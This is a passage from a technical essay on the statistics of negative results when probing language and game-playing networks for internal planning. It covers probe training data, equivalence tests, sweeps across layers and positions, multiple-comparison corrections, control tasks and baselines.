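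A real probe has to estimate the direction of that line from n training examples. One simple way is to average the hidden states in each class and take the difference between the two averages, w. With n/2 examples per class, each average has an error variance of 2/n in every dimension, so w has an error variance of 4/n. Across all d dimensions, the error in w has a squared length of about 4d/n. This error is roughly at right angles to the true difference, which has a squared length of Δ², so the length of w is about √(Δ² + 4d/n).

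Projected onto w, the two centres are only Δ²/√(Δ² + 4d/n) apart, while each cloud is as wide as before. Half of that distance takes the place of Δ/2:

accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n))).

The table below applies this to Δ = 1 and d = 5,376, the size of the hidden states that Sion probed. The last column shows how many test items are needed to detect the resulting gain with 80% power, according to the formula from the previous sections.

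| Training examples | Probe accuracy | Independent test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | about 1,110 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | about 160 |
| 100,000 | 0.675 | about 64 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | about 53 |

The number of test items needed therefore depends on the number of training examples, because a poorly trained probe has a smaller gain, which takes more test items to detect. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 training examples and 200 test items. If she assumes that her probe will reach 0.69, she will calculate a power of more than 99%. With that much training data the probe reaches only 0.54, so the actual power is about 22%.

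Limited training data hurts probes most when the signal is weak. Reducing Δ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the best possible accuracy from 0.69 to 0.60. With 10,000 training examples, it lowers the probe's accuracy from 0.61 to 0.53, so the probe achieves only about a third of the possible gain over chance.

These figures are not forecasts for real networks. The values in a real hidden state are usually correlated, so most of the variation may lie in far fewer than 5,376 directions, and a probe that exploits this can need less data. If the signal is in a single value, as in the first maze example, a penalty that pushes most weights to zero can also help the probe find it with less data. Some researchers reduce the hidden state to its few hundred most variable directions before training. This makes the probe easier to train but can discard the signal, so a null result applies only to the directions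 they kept.

### Learning curves

No formula gives the right number of training examples for a real network, so the practical check is a learning curve. The researcher trains the same probe on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training data, repeats this with several random subsets, and plots accuracy on a fixed test set against the number of training examples.

If the curve is still rising at the end, the probe has not yet learned all it can, and it is too early to conclude that the signal is absent. If the curve has levelled off above the baseline, the target is at least partly readable, and more data of the same kind will probably not add much.

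A curve that stays flat at the baseline is harder to interpret. In the Gaussian example with Δ = 1, accuracy rises from 0.515 with 125 training examples to 0.542 with 1,000. On a test set of 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 points, so this rise of 2.7 points could easily be mistaken for noise. Accuracy would reach 0.61 with 10,000 examples, but someone who saw only this curve might conclude that more data would not help. A flat curve is good evidence only if the weakest signal that matters would have produced a visible rise over the same range. A researcher can check this by adding an artificial signal of that strength to the hidden states and redrawing the curve.

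A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit them all by coincidence, as with the twenty mazes earlier, so accuracy on the training examples doesn't help here. This is one reason the learning curve matters for the null result on unchosen paths, where Sion selected the probe using 2,625 training examples from 226 families.

### Can a researcher calculate the required data in advance?

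*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for estimating how many examples a probing study needs. A small pilot study first compares two set-ups on the same task. These normally differ either in the network that supplies the hidden states or in the type of probe. Let R₁ and R₂ be their accuracies in the pilot. The method looks for a training set large enough that each probe's accuracy is very likely to be within |R₁ − R₂|/2 of the best that its type could achieve. If R₁ and R₂ were the best accuracies that the two types could reach on the pilot data, this would keep the better set-up ahead.

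To find that size, Zhu and colleagues use a textbook result for a finite set F of possible probes. With probability at least 1 − ε, the accuracy of the trained probe differs from the best in F by no more than

√(2 log(2|F|/ε) / n),

where |F| is the number of probes in the set. They choose ε = 10⁻⁸ and add validation and test sets that are each a quarter of the size of the training set.

Zhu and colleagues count the probes incorrectly. A logistic-regression probe for a hidden state of D numbers has D + 1 weights, and each weight can take 2³² values if it is stored in 32 bits. They take |F| to be 2³² × (D + 1). But the weights can vary independently, so the correct count is (2³²)^(D + 1). For D = 768, this raises log |F| from about 29 to about 17,000.

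In one comparison, the recommended size was 22,263 training examples, but the same formula with the correct count gives about eight million. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 65,536 training examples, Zhu and colleagues give a margin of 0.039. The correct margin is about 1.7, which is useless because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. The recommended sizes therefore have no theoretical guarantee. The corrected sizes aren't a sensible target either. Bounds of this kind cover the worst case, and probes usually learn from far less data, so a learning curve is a better guide.

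The other half of the study does not depend on the bound. Zhu and colleagues used McNemar's test and Card and colleagues' simulation method to find how many test items gave a power of at least 0.8. Their comparisons included BERT, GloVe (an older method that gives each word a fixed vector), and deliberately damaged versions of both.

| Comparison | Task | Test items sufficient for a power of 0.8 |
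|---|---|---|
| BERT and BERT after further training on scrambled text | Detect two swapped words | 256 |
| GloVe and GloVe with added noise (variance 0.1) | Tell past from present tense | 1,024 |
| GloVe and GloVe with added noise (variance 0.03) | Tell past from present tense | up to 16,384 |
| BERT and GloVe | Tell past from present tense | 4,096 |
| Logistic regression and a probe with 20 hidden units, both on BERT | Classify sentence length | 3,072 |
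| The same two probes | Detect two swapped words | more than 16,384 |

For the two comparisons with added noise, Zhu and colleagues report the power but no recommended training size. In every other row except the last, the recommended training sets corresponded to test sets at least as large as those in the table, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that their recommendations provide enough power. For the same task and type of probe, adding slightly less noise multiplied the required number of test items by sixteen.

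In the last row, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the comparison "collapses", meaning that the two set-ups are effectively identical, because a test on 16,384 items found no significant difference between them. But the test could have missed a small difference, so the non-significant result does not show that there is none.

The method also cannot establish a null result about lookahead, even with the error corrected. It estimates how much data would be needed to reproduce an observed difference reliably. A null result provides little or no difference to start from, and as |R₁ − R₂| approaches zero, the recommended number of examples grows without limit. Small differences in a pilot are also mostly noise. In the comparison between BERT and GloVe, one pilot size led to a recommendation of 158,315 training examples and another to 4,600,037. Card and colleagues warn against the related mistake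 of calculating a finished experiment's power from the effect it found. That calculation only restates the p-value. Two probes that perform equally badly may also both be undertrained. To claim absence, a researcher has to decide before the test how large an effect would count against the claim.

### Why p > 0.05 does not show absence

The p-value is the probability that a guessing probe would score at least as well as the actual probe did. If it is above 0.05, guessing could easily have produced the score, but this does not rule out a real signal. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, a large p-value shows only that the data are not surprising if the effect is zero. Concluding that there is no effect is a common mistake. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

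An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some stated size, but not that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, δ, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. If the data would be surprising under that assumption, she can reject any effect of size δ or more. The standard procedure tests against both a lower and an upper limit, since an effect could go in either direction. For a claim that lookahead is absent, the upper limit is usually the one that matters.

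The researcher can set an upper limit on the probe's accuracy by adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured value. If this limit is below chance plus δ, she can reject a gain of δ at the 5% level. The table shows four possible results when chance is 50% and δ is five points. Its lower limit is 1.96 standard errors below the measured accuracy, and a result is significantly above chance if that limit is above 50%.

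| Test items | Measured accuracy | Lower limit | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 52.0% | 45.1% | 57.8% | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 50.5% | 48.3% | 52.3% | No gain as large as five points |
| 2,000 | 52.5% | 50.3% | 54.3% | A gain, but smaller than five points |
| 2,000 | 56.0% | 53.8% | 57.8% | A gain, possibly five points or more |

The first two results have p > 0.05, and a paper might report either as "the probe performed at chance", but only the second is evidence of absence. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend extending the procedure to test whether the effect is larger than δ, which would settle whether the gain in the last row is that large.

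More data can turn an inconclusive result into a clear one. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points and the researchers care only about differences of at least half a point. With 15 people in each group, the data can rule out neither a difference of zero nor one large enough to matter. With 200 in each group, the same difference is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than half a point.

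If the true gain is zero, a one-sided equivalence test at the 5% level needs n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25/δ² items to rule out a gain of δ 80% of the time. This is about 620 items for a δ of five points and about 3,900 for two points. If the network carries a signal that raises accuracy by one point, ruling out a five-point gain takes about 970 items, because the true accuracy is closer to the limit.

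The choice of δ needs a justification, preferably one based on cases where lookahead is known to exist. A researcher who studies a network similar to Leela, for instance, might reasonably decide that even a tenth of the chess probe's gain over the randomly initialised copy would count against her claim that the network does not look ahead. Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect, but that is a weak basis for such a claim. Someone with only 50 test items could set δ at 20 points and declare the signal absent, although a gain of 15 points might matter a lot.

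An equivalence test accounts only for noise in the test set, so it bounds the accuracy of the probe the researcher trained, not the accuracy a better-trained probe could reach. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 training examples, the probe's true gain is 4.2 points. With enough test items, an equivalence test would correctly rule out a gain of five points or more for that probe, even though a linear probe with unlimited training data would gain 19 points. The researcher therefore needs a learning curve as well as an equivalence test.

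### How much should a null result change anyone's mind?

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a signal is present after a null result. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the hidden states carry a signal of the size the experiment was designed to detect. If the signal is absent and the false-positive rate is 5%, the experiment gives a null result 95% of the time. If the signal is present, it gives one with probability 1 − power. Therefore

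P(present | null) = (1 − power) / ((1 − power) + 0.95).

| Power | Probability that the signal is present after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 5% |

At a power of 0.35, the null result is only weak evidence that the signal is absent. Even at the conventional power of 0.80, a null result would leave about a one-in-six chance that the signal is there.

How much a null result should settle also depends on how likely the signal seemed beforehand. Suppose a network plays so well that an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that its hidden states carry the signal. A null result should lower that only to 46% if the experiment had a power of 0.80, and to 17% even if it had a power of 0.95. A sceptic who starts at 20% should move only to 15% after a null result with a power of 0.35, so she learns little from an experiment that seems to confirm her view.

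This calculation must use the power of the whole experiment, including training the probe. The researcher with 1,000 training examples and 200 test items believed her power was above 99%. If she starts at even odds and gets a null result, she will conclude that the chance of a signal is below 1%. With her actual power of 22% and her significance threshold of 2.5%, the chance is 44%.

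## Did the search cover the right layers and positions?

A capable probe with plenty of data will still fail if it reads the wrong hidden states. A single input often produces thousands of hidden states, and a future state may be readable from only a few of them.

### Where future information appears

Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state at each position. The lowest layers come too early for the model to have computed much about the future. The highest layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which can make information about later tokens harder to read. A probe may therefore succeed only at layers in between.

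In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. They tested how well a single hidden state predicts the next token and the three after it. Their most successful method copied the hidden state into a second run of the model, in which ten trained vectors replaced the original text. They trained a separate set of vectors for each layer to make the second run continue as the original had.

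Accuracy on the immediate next token was highest at the last layer, but accuracy on the token after it peaked at layer 14, at more than 48%, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only token-pair frequencies. A researcher who searched only the last layer would have missed much of this signal. A weak probe can also miss much of it, even at the right layer. At layer 14, when the last token began a lowercase word, the trained vectors gave an accuracy of 51.9%, while the better of two linear methods reached 26.4%.

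Position also matters. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, saved the hidden states of the language model Gemma-2-9B around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. They inserted the states from one position at a time into an otherwise blank prompt and had the model continue from there. Over 20 pairs of topics, the generated text's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for positions before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

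Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model is relatively short-sighted. But a model that starts generating in the middle of a paragraph will usually continue that paragraph, even if its hidden states also contain information about the next one.

In a separate test on a 42-layer model, layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on the topic of the next paragraph. Information may thus be readable across about ten layers but appear abruptly from one position to the next, so a first search can skip some layers more safely than it can skip positions.

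### The rhyme at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a plan at a single position in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to start looking for a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the last word of the line.

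Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network, rather than training a probe for the rhyme. The replacement is made of 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced the output "rabbit" back through the features that had contributed to it. Several important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

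Since the replacement only approximates the network, Lindsey and colleagues tested the finding by changing activations in the original model. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", at one position at a time. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that they suited "habit". When they injected a word in each of 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

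The planning features were active only at the line break, so a probe for them at any other position would have found nothing. Averaging over positions can also hide such a signal. Suppose a probe predicts which of two rhymes is coming, and is right 95% of the time at the line break but 50% of the time at 19 other positions. Its average accuracy is about 52%, and reliably distinguishing that from chance would take about 3,900 independent test items.

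Researchers also can't assume that a probe trained at one position will work at others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe direction fitted at the last token of each text did not transfer to scoring every token. Hidden states at other positions can have a different mean and spread, so each position may need its own probe.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their replacement network may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. The other poems are therefore not good evidence that the model sometimes improvises.

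### Plans that a site-by-site search can miss

Probing every site separately can miss information that is spread over several positions. Suppose each of 100 positions carries a faint signal about the next turn in a maze, so that the best possible probe at any one of them is right 54% of the time. If the noise at each position is independent, a probe that reads all 100 together can be right 84% of the time.

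Each position may also be uninformative on its own. Suppose the network stores a and b at different positions in the earlier maze, where the turn is left when the two numbers (each +1 or −1) agree. Every single-site probe then performs at chance, whatever its capacity.

An attention probe can read many positions without needing a separate set of weights for each. It multiplies every hidden state h_j by a trained vector q to decide how much weight to give it, and by another vector v to get its contribution to the score:

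score = Σ_j exp(q · h_j)(v · h_j) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j).

*ReLope* (2026) uses a single q for all positions, which adds only as many trainable numbers as there are in one hidden state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version that first passes the hidden states through a small neural network, then sums several such scores, called heads.

Two heads are enough for the maze example, even without that extra network. If the probe reads only the two positions, one head can return roughly the larger of a and b, because a large q gives nearly all the weight to +1 whenever the numbers differ. The other head can reverse both vectors and return roughly minus the smaller number. Their sum is about 0 when the numbers agree and about 2 when they differ, so a threshold of 1 gives the right turn.

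A network may also keep information at an earlier position and fetch it when needed. Transformers use attention to move information between positions, so they don't need to copy a plan forward at every step. A maze solver might work out its route while reading the map, store it at the last token of the map, and look up one turn at a time. A probe at the token just before each move could then find the next turn but nothing about the one after it.

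*Where's the Plan* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that most of the open models it tested relied on the rhyme word in the first line rather than on the line break. But that word already determines the rhyme sound, so finding the sound there does not show that the model has chosen a word in advance. It would be better to probe for which of several rhyming words the model will use.

Finally, a network may not form its plan until it has started generating the output. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that features for its rhyme word affected the output only at the final token. In programming tasks, the position of the earliest sign of planning varied widely. In one program, a feature for a later "2" already mattered at the word "find", 162 tokens before the formula that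 used it. In another, a feature for "sort" first mattered at the tab just before the line of code that used it.

A search limited to the prompt can't detect plans that the model forms while generating its output. To look for those, a researcher records hidden states during generation and trains probes to predict tokens the model has not yet produced. She should report accuracy separately for each distance to the target, because predicting a token from the position just before it is ordinary next-token prediction.

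### Designing a sweep

A search over many sites is called a sweep. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List the sites in advance, and define positions by their role, such as "line break", rather than by number. Ma and Rui note that Gemma-3 splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them. The word before the comma is therefore two positions before the line break in Gemma-3 but only one in the others.
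2. Divide the data into training, development and test sets, and keep all items from the same text or game in the same set.
3. Train a separate probe at each site, and use the development data to choose its settings and the sites to examine more closely.
4. Fix those choices and run the probes once on the test data.
5. Report the accuracy and its upper confidence limit for the whole grid of sites.

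Reporting the full grid of scores across layers and positions is important because the best score alone does not show how strong the evidence is at the other sites. A band of neighbouring layers that all score slightly above chance deserves a closer look, even if none of them is significant. Joint probes over several positions belong in the same report, since single-site scores do not cover them.

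### The cost of testing many sites

Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so probing each layer at 200 positions gives 12,400 sites. If no site carried any signal, a researcher using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors at each site would still expect about 12,400 × 0.025 = 310 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this mistake on a randomly initialised BERT. Without a correction for the number of tests, some components of its hidden states correlated significantly with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. The title refers to a 2009 study that found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon. *Go Figure* (2025) summarises that study as showing the need to adjust for multiple comparisons.

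The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Here, 0.025/12,400 is about 0.000002, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.61 standard errors. To detect a gain of five points over a chance level of 50% with 80% power, the researcher then needs

n ≈ (4.61 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 3,000

independent test items instead of 784. If she applies the correction but keeps only 784 items, her power at a site with that gain falls from 80% to about 3.5%. A correction that guards against false positives can therefore cause a false null unless the test set grows with it.

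Choosing one site on the development data avoids a multiple-comparisons correction on the test data, but the search can still miss a real effect by choosing the wrong site. Suppose one site has a gain of five points and the scores at all the others vary independently around chance. That site would get the highest score only about one time in seven with 784 development items, and about 93% of the time with 3,000.

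Permutation of the maximum is a correction that often loses less statistical power. The researcher keeps every probe's predictions on the test set, shuffles the test labels, and scores the predictions from all the sites against the shuffled labels. She repeats the shuffling and scoring thousands of times, recording only the highest score each time. Her threshold is the value that only 2.5% of those highest scores exceed. If several items come from the same text, the shuffle has to preserve that grouping. Brain-imaging researchers also use permutation tests, and *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) cites a 2002 primer on them by Nichols and Holmes.

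Neighbouring sites have similar hidden states, so their probes tend to be right by chance on the same examples. Shuffling the labels in the same way for all sites preserves this overlap, so this method needs less data than the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't account for it. The table shows the saving if 12,400 sites behave like 100 independent ones, where 100 is an illustrative number.

| Test | Threshold in standard errors | Items needed to detect a five-point gain |
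|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.96 | 784 |
| 12,400 sites, Bonferroni | 4.61 | about 3,000 |
| 12,400 sites, permutation of the maximum | 3.48 | about 1,870 |

These figures are for finding a signal. To rule out a five-point gain everywhere, the upper confidence limit must be below 55% at every site. Testing many sites does not make a false claim of absence more likely, because if one site has such a gain, its own test still has at most a 5% chance of ruling it out. But among thousands of sites with no signal, a few will probably score high enough by luck to block the claim. If the 12,400 sites are independent, the researcher needs about 3,300 items for an 80% chance of ruling out the gain at all of them, compared with about 620 for a single site.

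Running interventions everywhere takes even more computation. For Gemma-2-2B, testing 16,000 features at each of 26 layers and 100 tokens would require about 42 million tests per prompt. Nainani and colleagues put the number at 4.2 million, apparently by mistake. They make the search practical by keeping only features that help explain the next token, but this excludes a plan that has not yet influenced that token.

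### Choosing a layer

A researcher with the resources to study only one layer in detail can choose the layer where the probe for the future state scores highest, as long as some of the scores are clearly above chance.

Suppose a researcher trains probes at 17 layers and tests them on 200 development items, but none of the probes has learned anything. Each probe's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the highest of 17 independent scores will average about 56%. Every layer is equally likely to get the highest score, so choosing the layer that did is the same as choosing at random. If the target is readable at one layer but the probes had too little data to learn it, she has about a one-in-seventeen chance of picking that layer. A null result on fresh data at the layer she picks is therefore weak evidence about the other sixteen.

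A positive control is a better guide to which layer to probe. The researcher trains probes for something the network is known to represent, such as the next turn on its chosen route, and picks the layer where they work best. Accuracy on a known target can differ enough between layers for 200 items to reveal the difference. In a follow-up experiment by Sion, a layer chosen by a near-chance score gave 39.9% accuracy on a known target, compared with 75.2% at another layer.

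The control used to choose a layer should resemble the future state as closely as possible. In GPT-J-6B, the next token would have been a misleading control for later tokens, because it was most readable at the last layer, while later tokens were most readable in the middle layers. Testing several layers on either side of the chosen one is also sensible.

### Wording the claim

A negative claim should state which layers and positions the researcher probed and which she did not. The table shows what a null result does not rule out as the search covers more of them, even with strong probes and plenty of data.

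| Sites searched | What the network might still have |
|---|---|
| One layer at the last prompt token | A readable plan at another layer or position |
| All layers at the last prompt token | A plan at an earlier token, which it fetches when needed |
| All layers and prompt tokens, one site at a time | A plan spread over several positions |
| The same sites, with joint probes as well | A plan that it forms while generating the output |

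For a maze-solving language model, a suitable statement might be: "At the last prompt token, probes with up to 128 hidden units beat chance by less than five points when predicting the second turn at each of the 62 layers. We did not probe earlier tokens or tokens generated after the prompt, or combine positions." This rules out a second turn that such probes can easily decode just before the first move, but not a route stored in the map's tokens or one that the model works out after it starts moving.

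## What do control tasks and baselines add to a negative claim?

A probing experiment gives a null result when the probe fails to beat some comparison, so the conclusion the result supports depends on which comparison was used. The simplest is guessing. Researchers also compare their probes with probes that learn random labels, read the input instead of the hidden states, or read an untrained copy of the network.

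### How control tasks work

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to catch probes that succeed by memorising. One of their real tasks was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the matching control task, they assigned each distinct word one of these labels at random and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence.

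The experimenters made up the control task's labels, so the network could not have learned them. A probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its hidden state and memorising that word's label. It has to guess the label of any word missing from its training data, so even a probe that memorises perfectly will score below 100%.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results for four probes of ELMo's first layer.

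| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe barely beat the linear ones on the real labels, but it was far better at memorising. It could have got many labels right by memorising each word's usual label, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

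### What a control task shows about a failed probe

A control task is less useful for a null result because there is no high score to explain. If the probe fails on the future state but learns random labels well, the training code probably works and the probe can store many arbitrary associations. This does not show that the probe could have found the future state if the network represented it.

In the compass example, the hidden state contains the walker's heading, a, and the planned turn, b, and the label is their product. Suppose that each maze also has one of 50 names, unrelated to its route, and that 50 other numbers in the hidden state indicate the name. A control task gives each name a random label, west or east. A linear probe scores 100% on this task by putting a positive weight on the names labelled west and a negative weight on the rest, but the same type of probe scores only 50%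 on the real labels.

Choosing a probe for its selectivity can even cause a false null, because a more selective probe may be less accurate and miss a weak signal. In Hewitt and Liang's other task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the most selective probe they list was a bilinear one with dropout, which had a selectivity of 16.7 points and an accuracy of 90.4%. A probe with two hidden layers and the same dropout had a selectivity of about one point but an accuracy of 94.7%.

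Training on fewer sentences also made probes more selective on part-of-speech labels, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary labels do. For a null result, training on fewer sentences would discard data that the probe might need. Selectivity is also harder to estimate than accuracy, because subtracting a control score doubles the worst-case margin of error, as Zhu and colleagues show. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so making up for the subtraction takes four times as many examples.

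Control tasks can help explain why a probe failed to beat a baseline. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that randomly mixes the vectors of the words in a sentence. Probes with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech with 97.0% accuracy on ELMo and 97.1% on the untrained network. On the control task, which gives each word a random label, the same kind of probe scored about 88% on ELMo and 95% on the untrained network. Individual words were harder to recognise from ELMo's hidden states, so the ELMo probe probably relied on something other than word identity to match the baseline at tagging parts of speech. The similar tagging scores don't show that ELMo's second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech.

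### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. A lookup table with no trained weights can therefore do as well as any probe, by returning the word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Selectivity is higher for probes that memorise these labels badly. Pimentel and colleagues ask why that should count in a probe's favour, since learning a language involves a lot of memorising. They also interpret the comparison with the untrained network differently, as a sign that researchers need a better probe.

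On the mutual-information view, a probe learning a task is no different from the hidden states encoding it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that probing should measure usable information instead.

For a negative claim, a sensible compromise is to choose the probe by its accuracy on the real task and also report its selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that success on a control task can only come from the probe. It tests a method that uses prompts in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang's results also show that control accuracy depends on the network, since the same kind of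 probe memorised labels more easily from the untrained network than from ELMo.

The choice between accuracy and log loss may matter as much as the choice of control. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* treats selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' measure as nearly equivalent when both use log loss. In its experiments, however, selectivity measured by accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16 with their measure, and its correlation with selectivity measured by log loss was no higher.

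*Internal Planning in Language Models* cites this dispute as a reason to avoid probes. It trains an encoder to compress blocks of hidden states into a small set of codes, then measures the mutual information between codes. This avoids having to choose a probe, but the encoder may discard information about the future. Low mutual information is therefore no better evidence of absence than a failed probe, and the paper only compares values within the same experimental setting.

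### What failing to beat each baseline means

The table gives the conclusion that each comparison supports, assuming that the test had enough data to detect a difference that matters.

| Comparison | Conclusion if the probe does no better |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | The probe's first choice is right no more often than the most common answer |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | The method found no link between these hidden states and the target |
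| A probe of equal capacity that reads the input | The hidden states do not make the target more readable to such a probe than the input does |
| The same kind of probe on an untrained copy | Training has not made the target more readable to such a probe |

Only matching the accuracy of always giving the most common answer is the weakest of these results, because a probe can do so while reading real information. Suppose 70% of routes turn left, and one number in the hidden state is +1 or −1 equally often. When it is +1, 55% of routes turn left, and when it is −1, 85% do. The best guess is "left" in both cases, so the best possible probe scores 70%, the same as always answering "left". But knowing the number reduces the uncertainty about the turn from 0.88 bits to 0.80. Log loss would show this reduction and accuracy would not, so a negative claim should report both.

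Shuffled labels show what score the whole method produces when there is nothing to find, which may be higher than uniform guessing. *Refit the Probe* shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs, so every label kept its place in the sequence. One task, about the permutations of three objects, had six possible answers, so uniform guessing would score 16.7%. The shuffled-label probes averaged between 17.5% and 17.9%, close to the 17.7% that a probe could reach from position alone. With a large enough test set, a researcher who used 16.7% as the chance level might conclude that a probe had found a faint signal when it had learned only the position.

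*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early positions, and the control preserves this pattern by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the control. If a probe for a future state failed to beat a control like this, the researcher could conclude that the probe had found nothing beyond the effect of position.

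An untrained copy of a network is a strong baseline, because a random network still passes on its input in scrambled form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since a linear probe can already read much of it from the vectors for individual words.

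The sentiment result calls for similar caution. Each probe was trained on about 900 sentences, barely more than the 768 numbers in one of BERT's hidden states. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers, so more data might have made it significant.

The number of random copies matters too. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

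With ten copies, p can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, so the test would return a null result at the 5% level however well the trained network did. A significant result requires at least 19 copies.

*Dead Salmons* also suggests other comparisons, such as reinitialising only some parts of the network or applying the same random rotation to all its hidden states. The rotation comparison is uninformative about a failed linear probe. If Q is the rotation, then (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h, so a linear probe with weights Qw gives a rotated hidden state the same score that weights w give the original. The best linear probe is therefore exactly as accurate on rotated hidden states as on the originals, and cannot beat that baseline even if it predicts the target perfectly.

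### When the input predicts the target equally well

Suppose each maze's description mentions the colour of a door. The route turns left at the second junction in 80% of mazes with a red door and right in 80% of those with a blue door, and the two colours are equally common. A probe given only the description can reach 80% accuracy by predicting the turn from the colour. Another probe of equal capacity, given the hidden state from before the network's first step, also reaches 80%.

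The researcher can conclude that the hidden state does not make the turn more readable than the description does. But she can't rule out that the network represents the turn, because three quite different networks would give the same scores. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the turn remain with the best probe of each kind.

| What the network does | Input only | Hidden state only | Both |
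|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the door's colour and does nothing with it | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predicts the turn from the colour and chooses its first step accordingly | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Ignores the colour and works out the turn from the map, with 80% accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The network in the second row looks ahead, but it always predicts the turn that goes with the colour. Comparing scores cannot distinguish it from the network in the first row. An intervention might distinguish them by showing whether changing that part of the hidden state changes the first step.

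Assuming the network's mistakes are unrelated to whether the door's colour misleads, the network in the third row adds information that the colour does not provide, but a probe that reads both the description and the hidden state would still have an accuracy of 0.80. The colour and the network's estimate agree in 68% of mazes, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the probe can do no better than chance. The gain is in the probe's confidence, so it lowers the log loss from 0.72 bits to 0.54 without raising the accuracy.

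If the hidden-state probe had scored only 0.60, the most likely problem would be the probe. Hidden states nearly always determine the input, so some stronger probe could recover the door's colour from them and score at least 0.80. In Sion's main experiment, too, a baseline that used the text and the network's choice outscored the hidden-state probe.

The input probe should also be no more powerful than the hidden-state probe. A chess engine that reads the board would easily beat a linear probe of Leela's hidden states, but only because it would work out the moves itself. Giving both probes the same number of weights does not guarantee equal capability. In one of Sion's follow-up experiments, a bilinear control with a matched number of weights scored 0.403, while a linear control scored 0.571 on the same task.

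### Testing what the hidden states add

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a hidden state adds anything to a baseline, which they call conditional probing. One probe receives the baseline B together with the hidden state h, and the other receives B together with a row of zeros of the same length. The difference between their scores is the contribution of the hidden state. If the score is log loss, this difference estimates the conditional usable information,

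I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h),

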